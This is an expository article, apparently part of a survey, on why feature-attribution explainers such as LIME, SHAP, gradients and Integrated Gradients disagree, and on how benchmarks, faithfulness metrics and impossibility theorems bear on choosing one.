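For $f = x_1x_2 + 0.8x_3$, the analyst can treat $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one group. The group then scores 1 and $x_3$ scores 0.8, whether the analyst adds each to the baseline, removes each from the full row or computes Shapley values.

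An online summary, Papernotes' *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, describes how their algorithm, AGREED, finds the groups:

1. Start with every feature, or every small patch of an image, in its own group.
2. For each group, compare the score from adding it alone to the baseline with the score from removing it while all the other groups are still present.
3. Take the group with the largest difference and merge it with the group it interacts with most strongly.
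4. Repeat until the remaining disagreement is small enough or the chosen number of groups is reached.

According to Papernotes, AGREED recovered the correct groups in synthetic data. On a marketing dataset, merging reduced disagreement overall, even between pairs of explainers that the algorithm did not directly compare. Merging worked better for an explainable boosting machine, whose interactions mostly involve two features, than for boosted trees with more complex interactions. On images, with three neural networks, AGREED's patches produced less disagreement than a fixed grid or a standard segmentation method with patches of the same average size.

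Grouping features reduces disagreement partly because it leaves fewer attributions to compare. If all the features are in one group, every explainer gives that group the whole difference from the baseline, and the explanation is useless. The number of groups should therefore be reported with any agreement score. Grouping also doesn't resolve disagreements caused by different baselines. The linear example has no interactions, so AGREED would leave its features separate, and Gradient×Input and Shapley values would still rank different features first.

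A group's score can also be hard to use. In their conference slides, Laberge and Ahmad ask, "How do we interpret the contribution of a group???" A defendant who learned that age and prior crimes together had raised his risk score would not know which to contest. But if the model uses them only in combination, separate scores would give him a false sense of precision. He would learn more from a plot of the predicted risk for different ages and numbers of prior crimes than from either kind of score.

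### Different neighbourhoods

Explainers also differ in how far they move from the case when testing the model. Suppose a tree model adds 30 percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone with ten or more prior crimes, and a defendant has eight. The gradient at eight is zero. A method that tries values between seven and nine also finds no effect, but one that tries values up to 15 finds a large effect. *XALIGN* likewise lists curved decision boundaries and regions with little data among the places where LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP may conflict.

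LIME's neighbourhood is wider than the word "local" suggests. By default, its software for tabular data sets the width $\nu$ to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. At this width, an artificial row in which every feature has left its original bin gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a row in which none has. To check whether the width is causing a disagreement, an analyst can rerun LIME with the width halved and doubled. If the feature ranking changes substantially, it depends on how the software defines "nearby".

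### How the data affect explanations of tree models

Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, 2025) varied the data to see which explainers had trouble with correlation, noise and irrelevant features. They compared six explainers for tree-based models: LIME, a similar local surrogate method, three versions of SHAP, and Tree Interpreter, which splits a prediction into contributions from the features along a tree's decision path. They used four real datasets and 24 synthetic ones with two features each.

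The outcome depended on a combination of both features in half of Ayad and colleagues' synthetic datasets and on only the first feature in the other half. They set the correlation between the features to 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1 and reversed none, a quarter or half of the outcomes as noise. LIME and the other surrogate method gave too much importance to irrelevant features, while Tree Interpreter was the most sensitive to noise. No explainer matched the intended importances on average.

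That last result is partly due to how Ayad and colleagues defined the correct answer. When only the first feature determined the outcome, they set the second feature's true importance equal to its correlation with the first, so at a correlation of 1 both features should score the same. But the decision trees trained on the noise-free data used only the first feature, even then. An explainer that gave the second feature a score of zero would have described the tree correctly but still counted as wrong. This error comes from mixing up the marginal and conditional rules.

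Their results on real data should also be compared with chance. On Adult Income, they report that most other pairs of explainers shared nine of their top ten features, but their version of the dataset has only 11 features, so any two lists of ten must share at least nine. On German Credit, which has 23 features, LIME shared six of its top ten with the SHAP versions, while two random lists would share about four on average.

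Ayad and colleagues recommend avoiding LIME and the other surrogate method when the data contain irrelevant features, and avoiding Tree Interpreter when the data are noisy. Both warnings are reasonable, but the synthetic data had only two features, so they can't show how serious either problem is in a dataset with dozens. They also advise choosing the faster versions of SHAP because all three give very similar explanations. On German Credit, the three versions did select the same top ten features, but KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP gave only seven of them the same rank. A lender who must list the main reasons for a refusal in order of importance should check whether the top few ranks differ before treating the versions as interchangeable.

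## Testing which explanation is right, and why the tests conflict

A lender who knows why two explainers rank the reasons for a refusal differently still has to decide which ranking is right. Agreement with other explainers can't show this, so researchers use two other kinds of test. One compares the explanation with ground truth, meaning attributions known to be correct, which exist only for synthetic data and for models simple enough to interpret directly. The other, which works for any model, alters the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how the prediction changes. Researchers call measures of this second kind faithfulness metrics.

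### Comparing explanations with ground truth

Synthetic data can provide the wrong ground truth for judging explanations, as it did in Ayad and colleagues' tests of tree models. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the general problem using a dataset whose labels depend only on features A and B, while C and D are merely correlated with A and B. An accurate model may rely on C and D instead, and an explainer that correctly ranks those two first then fails the test.

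Agarwal and colleagues' own data generator avoids the problem with A, B, C and D by making features independent within well-separated clusters of rows. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data must use the intended features. But independence also removes a common cause of conflict between explainers, their different treatment of correlated features. Alkhonini and Fkih did vary the correlation between features, and found that explanations got worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME's. However, they used XAI-Bench, an older benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues criticise for the problem with A, B, C and D.

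With a readable model, the ground truth comes from the model itself, as in the audit of heart attack predictions. Agarwal and colleagues ran six explainers on a logistic regression and a neural network for each of eight datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit. For the logistic regressions, they treated the coefficients as the correct attributions. These were the results on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 credit applicants with 23 features:

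| Explainer | Feature agreement with the coefficients | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.205 | 0.291 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.291 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.002 |

SHAP found barely more of the top features than random scores did, but this doesn't mean it misdescribed the model. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, so the gradient was bound to win this test. If the correct answer were $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$, Shapley values under the marginal rule would score 1 and the gradient would do badly. The gradient methods failed in Koenen and Wright's simulations, where the ground truth was each feature's effect on the outcome.

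The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is odd, because the method's attributions normally depend on each applicant's distance from the baseline. The software probably didn't multiply by that distance, a step some packages make optional.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, uses the other definition. The benchmark has three synthetic tasks with 20 features and three classes, and one neural network per task. For the linear task, the correct score of a feature is the size of $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight for the predicted class and $\bar{x}_i$ its average. One of the five explainers, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. It works like Gradient×Input with the average row as its baseline, but first filters the gradient $g$ through a matrix $M$ built from the gradients of all $n$ training rows:

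$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,(Mg)_i, \qquad M \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k g_k^\top$$

The filter keeps only the strongest directions of $M$, which removes gradients that are unusual in the training data. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the correct scores over four repetitions.

| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient×Input | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
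| Linear | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.696 |
| Sparse, nonlinear | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.358 |
| Interactions | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.431 | 0.230 |

No explainer led on every measure. LIME found slightly more of the top features on the linear task (91.5%, versus 89.5% for AGOP-IxG), and SHAP was ahead by 0.001 on the sparse task. The correlations are also better than they look, because 15 of the 20 features in the linear task have a true score of exactly zero. With that many ties, even an explanation that ranked the features perfectly but had no ties of its own could only reach 0.76.

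The lead of AGOP-IxG is harder to interpret, because the correct scores again describe the data rather than the network. Katakam's networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained random noise, so they must have learned some of the noise. The test therefore scores an explainer higher for filtering out that noise than for accurately showing what the network learned. Even the linear task is flawed, because its ground truth counts a feature as important when it has the same weight for all three classes and so can't affect which class wins. On the interaction task, the ground truth credits each feature in a product with the whole product, as occlusion does, so SHAP can score lower for splitting the credit between the features.

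For real data, Katakam used Remove And Retrain (ROAR), which replaces an explainer's top-ranked features with their averages, retrains the model and records how far its accuracy falls. On Adult Income and a credit card dataset, the five explainers' areas under the accuracy curve differed by less than 0.01. Integrated Gradients came first and AGOP-IxG last on Adult Income, while LIME came first and AGOP-IxG third on the credit card data.

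Katakam concludes that all five explainers identify comparably important features. But judging from the areas, the retrained networks still averaged 79 to 80% accuracy on Adult Income, compared with 81.5% for the full model. When accuracy barely falls, the test can't separate good rankings from bad ones. Adding a random ranking would show whether any of the five did better than chance. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues also object in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (2024) that retraining produces a new model, which can switch to other features. In their view, ROAR measures which features are informative in the data, not which ones the original model used.

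### Deletion and insertion step by step

Deletion tests the original model without retraining it:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue down the list.
4. Average the recorded outputs.

The deletion test replaces features with neutral values, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important. A good explanation should make the model's output fall quickly, so a lower average output is better. The insertion test starts from a row of neutral values and restores the original features in the same order, so a higher average is better.

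The linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$ shows how much the neutral value matters. As before, the case is (1, 5, 2), the features average (0.5, 5, 0), and the model returns 12. The table gives the output after each removal, with the average in brackets.

| Explainer | Order of removal | Replacing with zeros | Replacing with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 9, 5, 0 (4.67) | 10.5, 6.5, 6.5 (7.83) |
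| Gradient×Input | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 7, 3, 0 (**3.33**) | 12, 8, 6.5 (8.83) |
| Shapley values, marginal rule | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 8, 5, 0 (4.33) | 8, 6.5, 6.5 (**7.00**) |

Gradient×Input scores best when the test replaces features with zeros and worst when it replaces them with averages. It ranks $x_2$ highest, but $x_2$ is already at its average, so replacing it with the average changes nothing. Shapley values measure differences from the average, and they score best when the test uses averages. In any model that simply adds up the effects of its features, no explainer can score higher than one whose baseline equals the replacement value, because that explainer ranks features by how much replacing them lowers the output. Its top score therefore shows only that it and the test share a baseline.

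Gevaert and colleagues list the same weakness of average values and discuss two alternatives for images, random values and a blurred copy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, deletion scores computed with average values and with random values had a rank correlation of 0.85, while the correlation for insertion scores was only 0.54. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, compared six explainers on about 50 tabular datasets, using XGBoost and neural networks, and always replaced features with zeros. They leave the effect of this choice to further research.

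Like the marginal rule, replacement can create rows unlike any the model has seen, so the output partly reflects how the model handles strange inputs. To limit this, Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of an image's pixels in the deletion test. Koenen and Wright note a separate problem, which is that faithfulness metrics usually rank features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. If a feature strongly lowers the prediction, removing it early raises the output, which counts against an explanation that was right to rank it highly.

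In an additive model, insertion and deletion always prefer the same explanation. Interactions can set them against each other. For $f = x_1x_2 + 0.8x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros as replacements, compare two rankings:

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | **0.27** | 0.87 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0.33 | **1.13** |

Removing $x_1$ eliminates the whole product, so deletion scores a ranking higher if it puts $x_1$ first. Restoring $x_1$ has no effect until $x_2$ is restored too, so insertion scores a ranking higher if it puts $x_3$ first. Both metrics describe the model accurately, but deletion measures whether a feature is necessary for the prediction, while insertion measures whether it is enough to raise the prediction.

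### Metrics that rank the same explanations differently

Infidelity measures something else again. It adds a random change $I$ to the features and checks whether the scores predict the resulting change in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i \phi_i I_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so it treats the scores as slopes. Gradient therefore has a perfect infidelity of 0 in the linear example. For independent random changes with a standard deviation of 1, the infidelity is 7.25 for Shapley values and 20 for Gradient×Input. Each of the three explainers thus comes first on one of three tests, even though the model is linear and every score is exact.

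Implementation details can also change the order. Gevaert and colleagues first multiply all of an explanation's scores by the constant that fits best. In the linear example, this scaling reverses the order, giving 4.32 for Gradient×Input and 5.44 for Shapley values.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses another metric, the faithfulness estimate, which measures how well the scores match the changes in the prediction when features are perturbed. It runs from −1 to 1. If the perturbation sets one feature at a time to zero, the linear model's output drops by 3, 5 and 4. These drops equal the Gradient×Input scores, so Gradient×Input gets a correlation of 1. Gradient gets −1, the worst possible result, even though the same explanation has a perfect infidelity score.

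In 2023, *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared metrics for local explanations on tabular classification problems, found that the metrics disagreed, and concluded that users still can't tell which explanation is the most faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of the metrics infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

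Shanklin and colleagues argue that at least some such metrics measure different quantities, rather than measuring the same one badly. Requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves open which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In the deletion example, switching from zeros to averages changed only the altered inputs, and this alone changed the winner. Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must list the main reasons. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and find that the setting justifies some of its choices but not others.

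Conflict between metrics, which occurs when they rank the same explanations differently, is distinct from the disagreement problem, in which explanations rank features differently. Either can happen without the other being serious. Two explanations may have nothing in common, but if almost every metric scores the same one higher, their disagreement is easy to resolve. Metrics may also conflict over which of two explanations is better even when both have the same top five features in a slightly different order.

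### Large benchmarks on images

The largest of these benchmarks is LATEC, from Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It compared 17 explainers using 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness, on nine datasets of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three network designs for each type of data. These were some of the explainers' ranks on images, where 1 is best and 17 worst:

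| Explainer | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 6 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| KernelSHAP | 16 | 16 | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 16 |

ROAD is a deletion test that fills in the deleted pixels from their neighbours and adds noise. Sufficiency here measures whether inputs with similar explanations get the same prediction, unlike the version that keeps only the top features. LRP Attention, a variant of LRP for transformers, came first on ROAD and two other metrics. It came last on sufficiency, where ordinary LRP came first, so someone who tested only one metric could have recommended either method.

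Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on an explainer's rank more than random ranks would. The metrics did so in most cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and Deep-SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, Gradient×Input, DeepLIFT and one other method. An average rank is therefore much more informative for some explainers than for others.

Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, also known as Grad-SHAP, which they describe as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. Their results for point clouds don't support this. Its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0 out of 14, and seven explainers did better. LIME, one of the worst on images, had the best average rank on point clouds, at 5.2. They attribute such reversals to the lower dimension of point clouds, which suits methods that fit a linear model to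 perturbed inputs.

#### Changing the dataset or the network

Researchers disagree more about whether results carry over from one dataset to another. Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 explainers (though their list contains 17) using 14 metrics and eight image datasets, with one network for each dataset. On ImageNet, Deep-SHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of the images by most metrics. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every metric. They conclude that explainers need to be tested separately for each new use.

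That comparison changes both the network and the dataset, so it can't show which one mattered. MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, make a fairer pair because Gevaert and colleagues used the same network design for both. On MNIST, most explainers clearly beat random scores on nearly all metrics. On FashionMNIST, several of them, including SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, did much worse than the rest, so the dataset itself seems to matter.

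Duan, Li and colleagues varied the network and the dataset separately in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight explainers, six networks and four datasets, and deletes pixels starting from either the most or the least important. The rankings of explainers had a Spearman correlation above 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons when they changed only the network, in 5 of 18 when they changed only the dataset, and in none of nine when they reversed the order of deletion. The 0.8 threshold is demanding, since a correlation of about 0.74 is already statistically significant with eight explainers, but these results give little reason to trust a ranking from another network.

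Klein and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings generally carried over between datasets and networks for the same type of data. The two results may be compatible. LATEC combined many metrics, which evens out the quirks of any single one. It also included explainers that did badly on most image tests, and their consistently low ranks keep the correlation between rankings high even if the better methods change order. Most of the eight explainers in Meta-Rank are similar gradient-based methods, so small changes can reorder them.

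Duan and colleagues combined their 26 test cases into a leaderboard, in which Gradient×Input came first with a score of 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, and DeepLIFT third. The difference between two scores is the log-odds that one explainer outranks the other, so Gradient×Input would outrank Integrated Gradients only about 56% of the time. The top three all measure contributions relative to a baseline, as deletion does, which may partly explain their lead over the plain gradient.

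#### The 2026 benchmark with medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 explainers on ImageNet and ten medical image datasets, using six metrics and three networks. Overall, SmoothGrad did best on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on a vision transformer (ViT-Base), and occlusion on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. SmoothGrad came close to last on ViT-Base. Because CLIP and ViT-Base share the same basic design, Kowsar and colleagues infer that how a model is trained can change which explainer does best.

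Grad-CAM shows the conflict between insertion and deletion especially clearly. According to the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, it had the best insertion score (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165) of the 11 explainers on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Grad-CAM highlights large, coarse regions. Restoring a whole object quickly restores the model's confidence, but a coarse map can't pick out the few pixels whose removal would lower that confidence most.

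The overall ranks are less reliable than the individual scores. For the same network and dataset, Grad-CAM has an average rank of 2.67 in the main paper, which makes it the best, but 4.50 in the supplement. Ranking the methods on each metric from the published scores also gives Grad-CAM an average of 4.50, which puts Guided Backpropagation first with 3.83. The two localization metrics also have values identical to three decimal places in the ImageNet tables, although one should track the model's confidence and the other whether its prediction is correct. The average therefore counts the same result twice, which favors Grad-CAM because it does best on that result.

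### Results that survive a change of metric

The most dependable findings are about which methods perform poorly. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked 14th or lower out of 17 on average across LATEC's faithfulness metrics. Expected Gradients beat LIME on ten of those 11 metrics, so the choice between the two hardly depends on the metric. Deconvolution, an early gradient-based method, came last in Meta-Rank by a wide margin and was among the weak explainers on FashionMNIST. These results rule out some methods for image networks, but they shouldn't decide the choice for tabular data such as loan applications, because rankings can change with the type of data, as LIME's success on point clouds shows. Even on tabular data, LIME was nearly the best in Katakam's linear task but clearly the worst with interactions.

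Rankings can also be stable when the setting stays fixed. Duan and colleagues compared explainers on copies of one network saved at different stages of training, and the order barely changed after the first 100 of 200 rounds. In Katakam's two nonlinear tasks, average correlations varied by at most 0.01 across four repetitions with new data and new networks. A developer who regularly retrains the same kind of model on similar data could reasonably reuse a test result for a while. But the explainer that does best on average may not be best for a particular case. Gevaert and colleagues found that most metrics ranked the explainers quite differently from one image to the next, and even on ImageNet, DeepLIFT beat Deep-SHAP on 20 to 40% of the images by most metrics.

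One test replaces the network's parameters with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. It needs neither ground truth nor a replacement value. An explanation that stays much the same can't depend on what the network has learned. Gevaert and colleagues counted an explainer as failing if the correlation between its rankings before and after randomization was above 0.2 in absolute value. Guided Backpropagation failed on all eight datasets, while Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients had low correlations throughout. XRAI passed on MNIST, where its developers had tested it, but failed on other datasets.

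Passing is only a minimum requirement, because an explainer that produces pure noise would also pass. But a failure should outweigh a good average on other metrics. The clearest example is Guided Backpropagation, which fails despite having the best average rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 in the 2026 supplement.

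## Whether one explainer can be chosen and relied on

Tests of explanation quality can rule out some explainers, but several usually remain, and these may still explain the same prediction differently. An analyst who needs a single answer has to pick one of them.

### How analysts choose now

In the online study by Krishna and colleagues, 13 academics and 12 people from industry each compared five pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. When they saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends". For each pair of explainers, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most strongly, so participants saw fairly mild conflicts.

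Participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, but Gradient×Input in only 7.0%. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. Another 32% said that an explanation matched their intuition, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

None of these reasons shows that the chosen explanation describes the model better. All six explainers could be used on the network, so the data type didn't exclude any of them. Intuition is a particularly poor guide for an auditor. One participant noticed that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. If a model does rely on race, an analyst who rejects explanations that look wrong may reject the one that reveals it.

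The paper also reports that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving conflicts. That is 12 of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite explainer, five had no method, and the other two used a faithfulness metric. Even if the 14 were a random sample of analysts, the true share could be anywhere between about 60% and 96%.

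### The argument against relying on one explainer

The case against a single explainer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Explainers give conflicting attributions for the same prediction.
2. The conflicts affect features that people act on.
3. No agreed test shows which explanation is right.
4. The choice of explainer is therefore arbitrary, and so is any decision that rests on it.

The comparisons on real data support the first premise if "conflicting" just means that the rankings differ. But two rankings contradict each other only if they are answers to the same question. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes no sense, and that picking one is a modelling decision. A participant in the online study who answered "it depends" made much the same point, writing that the choice depended on whether they wanted to compare the case with a baseline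 or to understand the model's behaviour close to the case.

The second premise holds for only some predictions. It held for the loan denial in which two explainers disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the applicant. It fails when two explainers rank features with nearly equal scores in a different order, or differ only on low-ranked features.

As for the third premise, faithfulness metrics do conflict, but largely because they too measure different things. Someone who states a purpose can choose a test that fits it. If an applicant asks whether a slightly higher income would help, the explanation should predict the effect of small changes in income. It should instead divide up the gap between her score and other people's if she asks why she scored lower than they did. No test identifies the best explainer for every purpose, but that doesn't make the choice arbitrary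 for a given purpose, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

This is a good answer to the argument as it stands. One weakness is that people who receive explanations are rarely told what the scores measure, so an applicant can misread a chart as easily as the judge in the COMPAS example.

A purpose also seldom determines every setting. Suppose a lender wants to explain why an applicant scored lower than others. Compared with the average applicant, she loses three points for income and two for credit history. Compared with the average approved applicant, she loses four for income and five for credit history. Her largest loss comes from income in the first comparison and credit history in the second, although the purpose, model and formula are the same. Stating a purpose removes much of the arbitrariness from the choice, but not all of it.

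### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the idea of different questions a mathematical form. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that approximates the actual model $f$ around a case $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed, usually linear ones. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ produces random changes $\xi$ to the case, which define its neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in that neighbourhood.

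Eight explainers fit this scheme, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad's neighbourhood is the set of noisy copies of the case, and Integrated Gradients' is the line from a baseline of zero to the case. Both methods match the model's slopes. KernelSHAP's neighbourhood is the case with sets of features switched off, and it matches the model's outputs. DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM don't fit the scheme.

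The theorem concerns how far the model is from being simple. Let $d$ be the worst mismatch of the best simple model:

$$d = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

By the theorem, however well an explanation fits in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest mismatch is at least $d$. This follows from the definition of $d$, because every simple model has a mismatch of at least $d$ at some input, and the bound therefore holds in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

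For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of straight lines, and measure the mismatch by the absolute error. At $x_0 = 0.5$ the gradient gives the line $x - 0.25$. Its error is at most 0.01 between 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.25 at 0 and 1. Over the whole interval, the line $x - 0.125$ has the smallest maximum error of any line, 0.125, so $d = 0.125$.

The two lines in the example have the same slope, so they give the feature the same score. The theorem is about approximation error, and it doesn't prove that explainers must rank features differently. It also doesn't show that an explanation fails in the neighbourhood its user cares about, since the neighbourhood where it fails may contain only inputs that no real person has. For a linear model, $d$ is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

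The result helps answer the argument against a single explainer. Han and colleagues point out that once someone specifies the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one that minimises the loss there. However, it is the best only among simple models, and in a wide neighbourhood of a strongly curved model, even the best linear approximation may fit poorly.

In their experiments, which explainers did best depended on the neighbourhood. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, such as health and economic data, and explained 100 predictions. They then tested each explainer by altering the features it ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient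 did best.

They also propose choosing a method that reproduces the model exactly when the model is itself simple. For continuous features, this rule favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return a linear model's weights $w_i$, over methods that return $w_i x_i$. For yes-or-no features, it favours LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. For other discrete features, none of the eight methods satisfies this rule in general.

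The rule isn't fully neutral, because it assumes that the user wants to know the weights rather than, say, what raised a particular defendant's score. It also gives no clear recommendation for COMPAS, which has continuous features, yes-or-no features and counts such as the number of prior crimes.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result that counts more directly against particular explainers. It covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline's average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

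SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns whether their scores can show how the model's output would change if one feature changed a little. The three invented models below each take a single feature, income. The applicant's income is 1 and the baseline income is 0. Each model's output is linear between the points shown.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score for income | Gradient at 1 |
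|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Income therefore has the same score in models A and B, although earning slightly more would raise the applicant's output under A and lower it under B. Models A and C behave identically near the applicant, but income's scores in the two models have opposite signs.

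Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any score and any local behaviour under two assumptions. The baseline must put some weight outside the range of changes that the user asks about, as the income of 0 does here. The model class must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

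Now take any rule that uses the scores to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let its specificity be its lowest probability of being right for any model with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a sum of 1, so in the worst case no rule can beat guessing. This applies when asking whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better decision, and when asking whether the model responds to a feature at all.

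These are worst-case results, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset, explained 20 cases for each, and compared the scores with how the network's output changed when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

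Some of these failures come from how the experiments used the scores. When deciding whether to raise a feature, the researchers assumed that a high score meant raising it would raise the output. This fails even for a linear model, whose score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ has the opposite sign to the weight whenever the feature is below its baseline. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the researchers set the baseline to each feature's minimum, as one would expect, because $x_i - x'_i$ is then almost never negative. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every rule for interpreting the scores, including rules that account for the baseline.

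The same caution applies to their result for an average model. For random curves $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they report that the signs of the score and the slope differ 25 to 50% of the time. Their stated condition on the baseline does not guarantee that range. With $n = 2$ and a single baseline value of 0.87, which meets the condition, the signs differ only about 1% of the time.

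The theorem shows that the score can't rule out that a trained network behaves like model B, but not that trained networks often do. It also doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates the quantity it defines. In the table, both scores of 1 are the correct amount by which the output exceeds the baseline's. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but it isn't about whether two methods agree.

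Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger ones, they recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01, and knows that the output never changes faster than the feature. Five evaluations spaced 0.01 apart are certain to detect such an effect. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations detect an effect of this size over 90% of the time.

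Replacing SHAP with the gradient doesn't solve the problem in general. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might classify other cases more than the prediction alone does. They prove that the gradient is uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of any depth. This is consistent with the gradient's success with very small changes, because a slope at one point tells us nothing about other cases unless we know how fast the slope can change.

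Both methods become informative for simpler models, such as functions with limited slopes and curvature for the gradient and shallow trees for SHAP. An explanation is therefore more useful if it comes with a guarantee of how smooth or simple the model is. A developer who can query the model may already have this information, but a person who receives only a prediction and a list of scores usually doesn't.

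### When the provider chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, such as an analyst debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. The analyst wants an accurate explanation, but the bank may want one that is hard to challenge. The bank also controls the model and picks the explainer and its settings. It can choose an explanation that suits it without lying, because several different explanations may each be correct by their own definitions.

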